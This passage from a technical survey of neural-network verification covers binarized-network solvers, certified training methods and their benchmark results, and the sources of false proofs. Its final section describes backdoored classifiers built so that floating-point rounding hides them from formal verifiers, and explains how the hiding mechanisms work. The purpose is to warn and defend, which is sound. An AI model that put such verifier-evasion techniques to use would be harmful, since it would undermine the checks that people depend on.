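6. Now exactly two of x1, ¬x2 and ¬x3 are true. Two is even, which is a contradiction.

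Steps 1 and 2 are the new kind. To check step 1, a separate program assumes that x1 and x3 are both true, counts two true literals, and finds that y would have to be true. This checker has its own machine-checked proof of correctness, down to the machine code, so a bug in the solver cannot make it accept a false "unsat". The checker only tests the solver's proof against the formula, so it would not detect a mistake in translating the network, such as a wrong threshold.

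For counting, the certificate lists the solutions that ApproxMC found and includes proofs that there were no others. Yang and colleagues also rely on a machine-checked proof of the accuracy guarantee. The user still has to trust that the random choices were really random.

They tested the yes-or-no solvers on the 125 problems without a counterexample, since only those need a proof. They tested the counters on all 960 problems. The time limits were 500 seconds for yes-or-no answers and 5,000 seconds for counts.

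| Task | Tool | Answered | Answered and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (125) | CaDiCaL, using clauses | 77 | 77 |
| Yes or no (125) | RoundingSat, using inequalities | 123 | 67 |
| Yes or no (125) | CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 125 | 124 |
| Counting (960) | ApproxMCCert, using clauses | 663 | 41 |
| Counting (960) | ApproxMCCert-BNN | 832 | 827 |

Built-in neurons gave checked answers to 99% of the yes-or-no problems, compared with 62% for the best alternative, and to 86% of the counting problems, compared with 4%. RoundingSat answered almost everything, but its proofs took too long to check. The clause-based counter had a similar problem because its certificates must record the value of every variable in each solution, including variables used only for counting.

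On average, solving and checking together was 9 times faster than with CaDiCaL and 18 times faster than with RoundingSat, and counting was 218 times faster. These averages cover only the problems that both tools completed. For counting, that was at most 41 of the 960, so the speedup may not be typical of the rest.

CryptoMiniSat-BNN was also about twice as fast as MiniSatCS when neither had to write a proof. One difference is that CryptoMiniSat-BNN's reason clauses are shorter, so they rule out more cases. If 70 of a neuron's literals are true and its threshold is 50, MiniSatCS puts all 70 in the clause that explains a conflict, while CryptoMiniSat-BNN includes only 50.

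During development, running benchmarks through the proof checker exposed a bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN. When a neuron's output is false, the solver rewrites the constraint by negating its literals, so that it still has the form "at least k". The code failed to make the same change in the list of assignments the solver watches for, so the tallies could be wrong and lead to false deductions. Yang and colleagues say that the bug would have been hard to find through ordinary testing.

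It is uncertain how far these results extend to larger networks. Yang and colleagues took their problems from NPAQ's benchmark and say only that the network sizes vary. They describe earlier methods based on SAT solvers and counters as limited to "toy-sized" BNNs with hundreds of neurons and a few layers.

### Traffic signs

The annual competition includes much larger BNNs. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) describes the competition's traffic-sign benchmark, which has three networks with between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, trained on photographs of German road signs in 43 classes. The two networks that also contain real-valued parameters classify 96.5% and 95.3% of the German test images correctly, and the purely binary one classifies 81.5% correctly.

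For each network, the proposers chose three images and five radii, from 1 to 15 (presumably in brightness levels out of 255), which makes 45 properties. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists the same radii. In 2026, with up to 480 seconds per property, Ladner and colleagues recorded these results:

| Tool | Falsified | Verified |
|---|---|---|
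| α,β-CROWN | 36 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1 | 0 |

The other ten tools solved none. Since 36 of the properties are false, at most nine could be verified, and those nine may all be false too. The benchmark is therefore clearer evidence that these networks are fragile than that the tools are weak at proofs.

There is still good reason to expect weak proofs, because most leading tools enclose each neuron between straight lines, which fit the sign function's jump much less tightly than a ReLU's bend. Suppose a neuron's input ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. For a ReLU, the enclosing triangle is at most 0.05 high, and it shrinks along with the input range. The sign function jumps from −1 to +1, so its enclosure must be 2 high at the jump, however narrow the range. If the next layer adds up 100 such neurons, the errors can total 5 for ReLUs and 200 for signs. A smaller radius makes fewer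 neurons unstable, but each sign neuron that remains unstable contributes as much error as before.

Integer programming has the same difficulty, which Kim and Luedtke attribute to its big-M constraints. A solver that counts true literals avoids this source of error because it relaxes nothing, but it may still have to search a huge number of cases.

None of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition is a specialised BNN solver, and neither Jia and Rinard nor Yang and colleagues report results on traffic signs. Jia and Rinard's larger CIFAR-10 design, with about 2.5 million weights and 62,000 hidden neurons, is comparable in size to the traffic-sign networks, so size alone would not rule out trying a specialised solver on them. But their training method zeroed about 90% of those weights and kept the thresholds low. Without low thresholds, MiniSatCS timed out on most images even for MNIST. It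 would probably also time out on a traffic-sign network trained in the ordinary way.

### What binarizing costs in accuracy

Binarization alone need not reduce accuracy much, since Courbariaux and colleagues found only a small gap on CIFAR-10. Most of the accuracy loss in Jia and Rinard's results came from the further steps that made the network robust and quick to verify. Their larger CIFAR-10 design reached 67.5% accuracy without defence, 53.9% after training against attacks, and 35.2% when the thresholds were also low.

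Real-valued networks have since moved well ahead. At radius 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition report leads the BNN by about 36 percentage points in both accuracy and certified accuracy. At 8/255, the leads are about 22 and 13 points. This is not a fair test of binarization, because the newer networks have a different design and benefit from years of progress in certified training. But anyone who chose the BNN for such images today would give up much accuracy and proven robustness for faster verification.

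A BNN makes more sense where a small device needs one anyway, or where the task is easy enough that little accuracy is lost. Its hidden layers also use whole-number arithmetic, which avoids the rounding errors that can invalidate proofs about real-valued networks. Traffic signs would be a useful test of the trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. Binarized networks already classify more than 95% of the German signs correctly, and an experiment could measure how much of that accuracy remains when sparse weights and low thresholds are used to make the network verifiable.

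## Training networks so that they can be verified

Jia and Rinard verified their binarized networks in a fraction of a second because they had trained them to be easy for the solver to verify. The same approach works for networks with real-valued weights. Changing the training while keeping the same architecture and verifier can raise the verified share of test images from about 1% to more than 60%.

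### Why ordinary networks resist verification

A sound verifier often cannot prove that a network is robust because the network isn't robust. Szegedy and colleagues found a counterexample close to every image they tried. But a verifier can also fail to prove robustness for a network that withstands every known attack. The usual defence against attacks is adversarial training, which runs PGD on each training image and trains the network on the altered images it finds. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network this way for a radius of 2/255. The network classified 73% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500.

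The bounds on such a network are loose because small errors grow from layer to layer. Suppose each neuron has 100 inputs, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and each input may change by up to r. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the neuron's total typically changes by about r. A box must cover the worst case, in which all the changes add up to 100 × 0.1 × r = 10r. A ReLU halves the width of an interval centred on zero, so the box grows about fivefold per layer, or more than 15,000-fold over six layers. Linear bounds usually grow more slowly, but they too become loose when many neurons are unstable, and branch and bound may have to split each unstable neuron.

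Training can reduce this growth by making weights smaller, or by moving neurons away from zero so that they stay stable over the whole perturbation set.

### Training on the worst case

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it does on a training example. The usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the margins against the rival classes:

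loss = log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …)

The training loss is close to zero when every margin is large, and it rises as any margin falls. A network trained for robustness should have a low loss at the worst input in the perturbation set, but finding that input exactly is as hard as verification. PGD may underestimate the worst-case loss because it can miss that input. Computing the loss from proven lower bounds on the margins gives an estimate that is never too low. Certified training minimizes this second estimate.

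Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced a general method for it in 2018, called differentiable abstract interpretation, or DiffAI. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Enclose the perturbation set in a shape, such as a box or a zonotope.
2. Pass the shape through the network with the rules of its abstract domain.
3. Find the lowest margin against each rival in the final shape, and compute the loss from those margins.
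4. Compute how the loss changes with each weight, and move every weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

Standard training software can carry out step 4 because the rules for boxes and zonotopes consist of ordinary arithmetic, absolute values and maxima, which it can differentiate through as it does through the network itself. A weight that widens the bounds raises the loss, so training reduces that weight.

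The example network from the earlier sections shows how much the choice of shape affects the loss. At the input (0, 0) with radius 1:

| Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the unchanged input | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Zonotope bound | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Box bound | −1.5 | 1.70 |

Suppose training adjusts only class A's bias a (initially 2.5), the weight v from each hidden neuron to class B's score (initially 1), and the size w of the four input weights (initially 1). Each hidden neuron can reach 2w, so the box bound on the margin is a − 4vw. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent on the box loss changes a to 2.58, v to 0.84 and w to 0.92, which raises the bound from −1.5 to −0.49. A second step gives a = 2.64, v = 0.72 and w = 0.87 and raises the bound to 0.14. Because the bound is now positive, boxes alone are enough to prove a property that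 originally required branch and bound or a joint relaxation.

The same two steps also moved the decision boundary. Along the x1 axis, the network now switches from A to B at 2.11 instead of 1.25. If the training data contain an example of class B at (1.5, 0), the network now misclassifies it. Real training balances many such examples, but the conflict between tight bounds and accurate classification remains.

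DiffAI can also mix domains. In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020) gave each neuron its own error term, as in a box, and a limited number of generators shared between neurons, as in a zonotope. They added layers that convert one kind of error into the other, which makes the analysis more precise or faster without changing what the network computes. They warn that in networks as deep as ResNet-18, the bounds can grow until the numbers overflow before the loss is computed. They therefore added a second loss partway through the network, which penalizes neurons whose intervals overlap. With these changes they trained a provably robust ResNet-34, whereas earlier methods had handled networks of up to about 230,000 neurons.

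### Interval bound propagation

In 2018 Gowal and colleagues showed that plain boxes work well in training if the radius grows slowly enough. Their method, interval bound propagation (IBP), is now the basis of most certified training. It stores each box as a centre c and a radius r for every neuron. For an input image x, c is x and r is ε at every pixel. A layer with weights W and biases b changes them to

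c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then gives the bounds

l = max(0, c′ − r′) and u = max(0, c′ + r′),

and the next layer starts from the centre (u + l)/2 and the radius (u − l)/2.

An untrained network has very wide boxes. If training used the full radius from the start, the quickest way to lower the loss would be to shrink the weights until the network gave every image much the same scores. Gowal and colleagues therefore increased the radius gradually from zero over hundreds of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). They also combined the ordinary loss with the box loss:

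κ · (loss at the unchanged image) + (1 − κ) · (box loss),

with κ falling from 1 to 0 as the radius grew.

Shi and colleagues shortened this schedule in 2021 by using smaller initial weights, which keep the boxes from growing too large early on, and a penalty that stabilises the first phase of training. They also put batch normalisation before every ReLU, which balances the numbers of active and inactive neurons. Current schedules typically raise the radius exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that. Training with a larger radius than the one to be verified can also help.

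Later researchers dropped κ as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues restored it and used an automatic search to choose its starting and final values. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search found an IBP network with 71.4% standard accuracy (the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly) and 55.5% certified accuracy. Shi and colleagues had reported 66.8% and 52.9%.

### The dual bound

Wong and Kolter developed another early method from the linear program in which a triangle encloses each unstable ReLU. Every linear program that minimises one quantity has a dual, a second program that maximises another. Any permitted solution of the dual, even one that isn't optimal, gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter's method calculates a permitted solution in a single backward pass through the network, much like back-substitution. For the example network, the bound is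 −0.5, the same as for zonotopes.

The hidden neurons need bounds too, so the method takes much more computation than IBP. Mirman and colleagues note that the earliest attempts at provable training, including the first version of this method, handled at most two convolutional layers.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks, even though tighter bounds bring the training loss closer to the true worst case. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes linear relaxations as consistently worse for training than boxes, although boxes are much looser. Jovanović and colleagues named the problem in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021).

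Part of the explanation is that a network adapts to the bound used in its training. One measure of this is propagation tightness, the true width of a network's output range divided by the width that boxes compute. In the untrained example network, h1 + h2 ranges from 0 to 2 but the boxes give 0 to 4, so the tightness is 1/2. Melis and colleagues cite experiments by Mao and colleagues in which IBP training improved tightness and training with other bounds did not.

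A network can adapt so closely to the bound used in training that a more sophisticated bound proves less about it. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested IBP-trained text classifiers against synonym substitution. For two networks of the same design, boxes proved robustness for 46% and 51% of documents, while CROWN-IBP, which uses boxes for the hidden neurons and linear bounds for the output, proved it for 9% on each. Linear bounds can be looser than boxes because, like zonotopes, they may allow a ReLU's output to be negative.

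Adaptation explains why IBP-trained networks suit boxes, but not why gradient descent has more trouble with tighter bounds. Jovanović and colleagues identified two properties that matter besides tightness. The first is continuity. Gradient descent relies on a small change in the weights having a small effect on the loss, and some tight bounds jump. Take the margin

m = ReLU(x + t) + x + 1.5,

where x lies between −1 and 1 and t is a bias close to zero. The true minimum is 0.5, and the box bound is also 0.5. CROWN chooses the slope of the ReLU's lower line according to which side of zero the input interval extends further. If t is slightly negative, the slope is 0 and the bound is 0.5. If t is slightly positive, the slope is 1 and the bound falls to about −0.5. An arbitrarily small update to t can therefore destroy the proof, and the gradient just below zero gives no warning of it.

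The second property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the relationship is between the weights and the bound. In a box, the bound depends on each layer's weights in a simple way. In back-substitution, the lines for each neuron depend on l and u, which depend on all the earlier weights, and the final bound multiplies many such terms. Jovanović and colleagues found that modifying a relaxation to improve one property often made another worse.

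If the difficulty lies in the optimisation, smoothing the loss should help. De Palma cites work by Balauca and colleagues that smooths the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which made tight relaxations usable in training.

The paradox is also weaker than it first appeared. Kaulen and colleagues tuned IBP and CROWN-IBP with the same automatic procedure. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, CROWN-IBP had higher certified accuracy than IBP (60.9% vs. 56.0%) and higher standard accuracy (76.3% vs. 69.2%). At 8/255, IBP had slightly higher certified accuracy (35.4% vs. 34.4%). The best CROWN-IBP settings at 8/255 replaced the linear bounds almost entirely with boxes by the end of training, which fits the view that tight bounds become harder to train with as the radius grows.

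Other comparisons between training methods are less reliable. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compares MNIST networks trained at radius 0.3 and verified at 0.2 on 300 images. With α,β-CROWN as the verifier, certified accuracy was 87.3% for CROWN-IBP, 86.7% for a network trained with DeepPoly bounds, 81.7% for IBP and 61.0% for Wong and Kolter's dual bound. The IBP network is far from the best that IBP can produce, since the well-tuned IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 94.0% at the larger radius of 0.3. The higher accuracy of two tighter bounds here is therefore only weak evidence against the paradox.

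### What boxes can prove in principle

In principle, box-verifiable networks are expressive enough to classify well. The ordinary universal approximation theorem, which Albarghouthi describes, shows that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function, but it doesn't guarantee that they can be verified. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved a stronger version in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020). For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose lower and upper box bounds, on every box in the region, are within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum.

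In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), Mirman, Baader and Vechev then proved that, for any network that classifies just three points, box analysis cannot prove some true statement about the network's behaviour around those points.

A small family of networks shows how both theorems can hold. Choose a number s between 0 and 1, and let the margin be

m(x) = (1 − s) − ReLU(x − s) − ReLU(−x − s).

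For every s, this is positive exactly when x lies between −1 and 1, so the network is robust at zero for every radius below 1. For a radius r larger than s, the box bound is 1 + s − 2r, which is positive only if r is below (1 + s)/2. Boxes therefore prove robustness for radii below 0.5 when s = 0, and below 0.95 when s = 0.9. For any radius below 1, some value of s lets boxes prove robustness. But once s is fixed, boxes can't prove robustness for radii from (1 + s)/2 up to 1, even though the network is robust there.

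The approximation theorem therefore shows that an accurate box-verifiable network exists if a classifier's classes are separated by more than twice the radius, so poor results can't be explained by the lack of one. However, the network may be enormous, and the theorem gives no method for finding it. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues later showed in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient general construction exists. The limit theorem implies that box analysis will miss some true properties of a trained network, which is a reason to run a stronger verifier afterwards, but it doesn't rule out any particular radius. Other results that De Palma cites show that tighter relaxations can verify networks with greater representational power, so the choice of bound may still restrict what a network of realistic size can learn.

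### Mixing attacks with bounds

The best current methods train on a loss between the attack's estimate, which may be too low, and the box estimate, which is usually much too high. They do so in different ways:

- SABR uses a box smaller than the perturbation set. It runs PGD, places a small box around the input that PGD finds, and shifts the box inwards if it would stick out of the perturbation set.
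- TAPS divides the network in two. It passes a box through the first part and then runs an attack on the second part, searching among the hidden values that the box allows.
- MTL-IBP computes both losses separately and takes a weighted average.

In the example network, PGD might find the worst input (1, 0). With half the original radius, SABR's box would cover x1 from 0 to 1 and x2 from −0.5 to 0.5. Using this box instead of the full square raises the bound on the margin from −1.5 to −0.5 and lowers the loss from 1.70 to 0.97.

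The loss for MTL-IBP is

(1 − w) · (loss at the input PGD finds) + w · (box loss),

where w is between 0 and 1. (Papers usually write this weight as α.) With w = 0.1, and again assuming that PGD finds (1, 0), the example network's loss is 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 1.70 = 0.60. If PGD stays stuck at the original input, as it can in this network, the result is 0.24, which is below the true worst-case loss of 0.47. The mixed loss is therefore not a sound bound. This does no harm, because the loss only guides the training and a sound verifier checks the finished network.

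De Palma calls a loss "expressive" if adjusting a single parameter can increase it continuously from the pure attack loss to the pure bound loss. SABR and MTL-IBP are both expressive, which is useful because the best mixture of the two losses depends on the data and the radius. Using their own method, which resembles MTL-IBP, Melis and colleagues lowered the weight on the bound loss from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet. Standard accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped steeply.

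These networks take more computation to verify than networks trained on boxes alone. For the CIFAR-10 network in the original MTL-IBP paper, fast linear bounds gave a certified accuracy of 51.4% at 2/255, and complete verification gave 63.2%. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their best MTL-IBP networks at this radius, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the time to 208 hours without changing which networks came out best. They recommend designing training methods that produce networks needing little computation to verify, instead of relying on ever longer time limits.

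Two methods from 2026 first train a teacher network against attacks, which makes it accurate but almost impossible to verify. They then train a student network to imitate the teacher while also lowering a box loss. In De Palma's method, CC-Dist, the student copies the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, the student learns to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones. AD-CERT's students had higher certified accuracy in most comparisons, while CC-Dist's had higher standard accuracy.

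### Certified accuracies in 2026

Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP for the 2026 competition, including the two CIFAR-10 networks used earlier to show the effect of timeouts. Ladner and colleagues report the following results for all six. Most research on certified training uses CNN-7, a seven-layer design.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
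|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At a radius of 8/255, the verifier timed out on so few images that a better one could add at most 1.34 points to the standard network's certified accuracy. The network classifies another 20% or so of the images correctly but is not robust on them, so no verifier can certify them. Any larger gain at this radius has to come from training or from a different kind of network.

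The next table compares the main methods. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. The first three rows show Kaulen and colleagues' results with automatic tuning. The last row shows results for the competition network with the higher certified accuracy in each case.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
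| SABR | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| Competition networks | 83.5% / 66.0% | 57.2% / 35.5% | 41.9% / 28.4% |

The competition network scores highest on both measures at 2/255. On TinyImageNet, the tuned MTL-IBP network has the highest certified accuracy, about two points above the next best. At 8/255, the certified accuracies are within one point of each other, and the oldest method, IBP, is among the best.

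Differences of less than half a point mean little, because results varied by up to about that much when Kaulen and colleagues trained the same configurations with three different random seeds. AD-CERT's average gain over the best earlier ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet was 0.37 points. Many researchers, including Kaulen and colleagues in their main results, also choose training settings using the test images, which inflates the reported accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images, the networks almost always did worse on the test set.

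Results on larger problems are much weaker. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist reached 28.6% standard accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy at radius 1/255. Results on MNIST, by contrast, are close to their limit. At radius 0.3, well-tuned IBP certifies 94.0% of the images, and neither SABR nor MTL-IBP improves on that.

### The loss of accuracy

Training a network to be robust lowers its accuracy somewhat, but making it verifiable lowers accuracy far more at large radii. De Palma compared student networks with their adversarially trained teachers, which had the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy was 88.2% for the teacher and 81.6% for the student at 2/255, and 78.2% and 55.1% at 8/255. The student was also more vulnerable to AutoAttack at 8/255, with 36.8% of images classified correctly under attack, compared with 41.6% for the teacher. However, the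 verifier could prove nothing about the teacher at this radius, so the teacher may have weaknesses that AutoAttack missed.

One of several proposed explanations is that the box loss overestimates the worst-case loss and so restricts the network's weights more than robustness requires. Results from mixed training support this at small radii, where reducing the box loss's share of the training objective raised standard accuracy by about ten points and also raised certified accuracy. At 8/255, the same change raised standard accuracy by only about three points and did not improve certified accuracy.

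Poor tuning accounts for some of the lost accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues raised the standard accuracy of CROWN-IBP at 2/255 from a published 71.5% to 76.8%, and its certified accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9%. Their best settings generally devoted more of the training to unaltered images than earlier work had.

A third possibility is that ReLU networks are poorly suited to large radii. SortNet, whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, has a certified accuracy of 40.4% at 8/255, almost five points higher than any ReLU network in the table, with a similar standard accuracy of 54.8%. De Palma found that using a teacher did not significantly improve certified accuracy at this radius, and suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations there. It is unclear whether the limit comes from ReLU networks or from the box-based methods used to train them. SortNet's advantage disappears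 at smaller radii. At 2/255 it certifies 56.9% of the images, about as many as plain IBP and nine points fewer than the competition network.

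## When a verified result is wrong

Every certified accuracy given so far depends on the verifier's "unsat" answers being correct. An "unsat" can be wrong because the verifier has a bug, because rounding errors invalidate the proof, or because the network in use differs from the one that was verified. These problems need different remedies. Testing can expose a bug in the verifier, for example, but a proof from even a perfect verifier does not apply to a network that someone changes afterwards.

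### Bugs

Some mistakes are in the algorithm, such as the published check for one-colour patches that tests too few colours. Others are in the code, such as the faulty tallies that the proof checker exposed in Yang and colleagues' solver.

A bug that loosens a bound only slows the verifier down, but one that tightens a bound too far can produce false proofs. In the example network, both hidden neurons reduce the margin, so back-substitution has to replace each with its upper line. If a programmer mixes up the signs and the code uses the lower line h ≥ 0 instead, the bound on the margin is 2.5 at every radius. The tool then certifies robustness at radius 10, although the true limit is 1.25. To the user, this would look like an improvement, because the tool verifies more properties in less time.

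### Rounding

Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. From 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 up to twice that, it can represent only even whole numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216, which loses the 1. With 64-bit numbers, both lines give 1, but the same rounding error occurs at 2⁵³, about 9 quadrillion.

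A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and the order of addition is not fixed. Graphics processors split a sum among parallel units, and software libraries use different orders depending on the hardware and the number of images processed at once. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores on two machines, or even in two runs on one machine.

In an ordinary network, rounding errors are tiny. If a neuron adds 1,000 products whose absolute values total 10, the error in 32-bit arithmetic is at most about 0.0006, and usually far less. But a robustness proof only requires the margin to be above zero, so rounding can change the result when the smallest margin is very close to zero.

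*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents a systematic and efficient method for finding inputs to a trained network that refute a complete verifier's claims of robustness. It also describes networks constructed to make an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

Zombori and colleagues (2021) built a network with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes its behaviour, and chose its weights to cause numerical errors in the mixed-integer solver inside a complete verifier. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, repeated this attack on eight verifier set-ups. Five detected the backdoor. The three that missed it all refine their bounds with an optimisation solver.

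### Proofs about a different network

The network that runs may differs from the one that was verified, often because of quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. Suppose class A's score in the example network is 2.1. The smallest margin at radius 1 is then 0.1, so the network is robust. If a phone stores weights in steps of 0.25, the score becomes 2.0 and the margin falls to zero along the edge x1 = 1, which counts as a failure. The solution is to verify the quantised network.

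Differences in numerical precision and the order of operations are harder to deal with, because the network file stays the same. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce. They showed that a theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound.

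The tests started from an MNIST network with 98.11% accuracy. They added a backdoor that changes the predicted class, and a "detector" neuron that activates the backdoor when a sum differs from its usual value. The hardest detector to analyse adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it again in 64-bit arithmetic, which gives exactly 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³ instead, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, so the result is 0 and the backdoor activates. A verifier that adds the numbers in the listed order gets exactly 512. Widening its bounds to allow for rounding makes no difference, because no step in that order involves rounding.

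They ran the order-based networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a processor or graphics card, and batches of one or ten images. They also tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on 100 images.

| What opens the backdoor | Where it opened | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A different numerical precision | at the chosen precision | 10 of 10 |
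| A different order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| A different order, harder to detect | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| A different order, hardest to detect | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

When the backdoor opened, accuracy fell to 0.11%. The easiest order-based network, run with the PyTorch library on a graphics card, had 0.11% accuracy when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed batches of ten.

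The precision result is the most worrying in practice, because every set-up missed the backdoor and users routinely move networks between 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The hardest order-based backdoor never activated, so that failure is so far theoretical. All these networks were built to deceive, so the results are mainly a warning about networks from untrusted sources. A user could look for enormous weights, but an attacker could build up the same number from smaller weights over several layers.

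### Tests with known answers

On most benchmarks nobody knows the right answers, so a false "unsat" goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. In the 2026 competition, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of the vision-transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, proved 123. ACT's extra proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound tools, because they removed the images for which they had found counterexamples.

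SoundnessBench tests for wrong verified results by planting counterexamples that are hard to find. The 2026 version had 60 properties on two networks. Ladner and colleagues list 45 properties for which a tool found a valid counterexample, 14 that tools verified, and one left unresolved. SuperSimple, which attacks only with PGD, found no counterexample for any of the 45. α,β-CROWN found one for each, taking at least 20 seconds every time. Its developers had proposed the benchmark, so they knew how the counterexamples were hidden.

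Edoardo Manino, who proposed SAT ReLU, instead generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT logic formulas and translated each into a ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Only inputs of exactly 0 or 1 can be counterexamples, so even a tiny rounding error may cause a tool to miss them. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong or unsupported answers and CORA gave one, all on satisfiable formulas. The networks have a single hidden layer of at most about 700 neurons, so they don't test a tool's code for convolutions or deep networks.

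Developers can also test a verifier on any network by running random inputs from the perturbation set and checking that every neuron's value lies within its computed bounds. Any value outside them reveals a bug. In the example with the mixed-up signs, the bug gives the margin a lower bound of 2.5, and any input that activates a hidden neuron has a smaller margin. ACT includes such a check. The check can miss bugs that affect only rare inputs, but developers can use it without knowing the correct verification result.

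### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer in the regular track that the organisers counted as wrong. The published counts of wrong answers don't separate false proofs from cases where a tool reported "sat" without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on many benchmarks |
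| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on sheared digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The bug in Agate's counterexample files caused some of its penalties. NeuralSAT's 94 penalties are about 3.4% of its definite answers, and nnenum's 58 are about 4%. α,β-CROWN's one penalty was for a property that no other tool settled. No other tool's counterexample could have contradicted an "unsat" answer, so α,β-CROWN probably reported a counterexample that failed the check.

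A tool with no penalties may still have given false proofs. SobolBox's "unsat" answers are not proofs, yet it received credit for 204 of them and only two penalties in total. Most of its guesses may have been right, but that can't be confirmed from the scores.

### When is a counterexample valid?

Rounding also affects counterexample checks, because they involve running the network. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the 2025 organisers had found inputs that were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance for small errors and one with a little. The choice of tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place, held by NNV and nnenum according to Kaulen and colleagues.

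Allowing a tolerance on the inputs can change the property being checked. Suppose class A's score in the example network is 2.00005. At radius 1 the smallest margin is 0.00005, so the network is robust. But if the rules let inputs exceed the radius by 0.0001, the point (1.0001, 0) counts, and its margin is −0.00015, so the property is false under those rules.

The 2026 rules reject that point because inputs must now lie exactly within the perturbation set. But outputs may still miss their condition by up to 0.0001, so a tool that submits (1, 0), where the margin is 0.00005, gets full points even though the property holds.

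Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers' reference run also rounds numbers. For inputs extremely close to the boundary, the verdict may still depend on how the software computes the scores.

### Safer arithmetic

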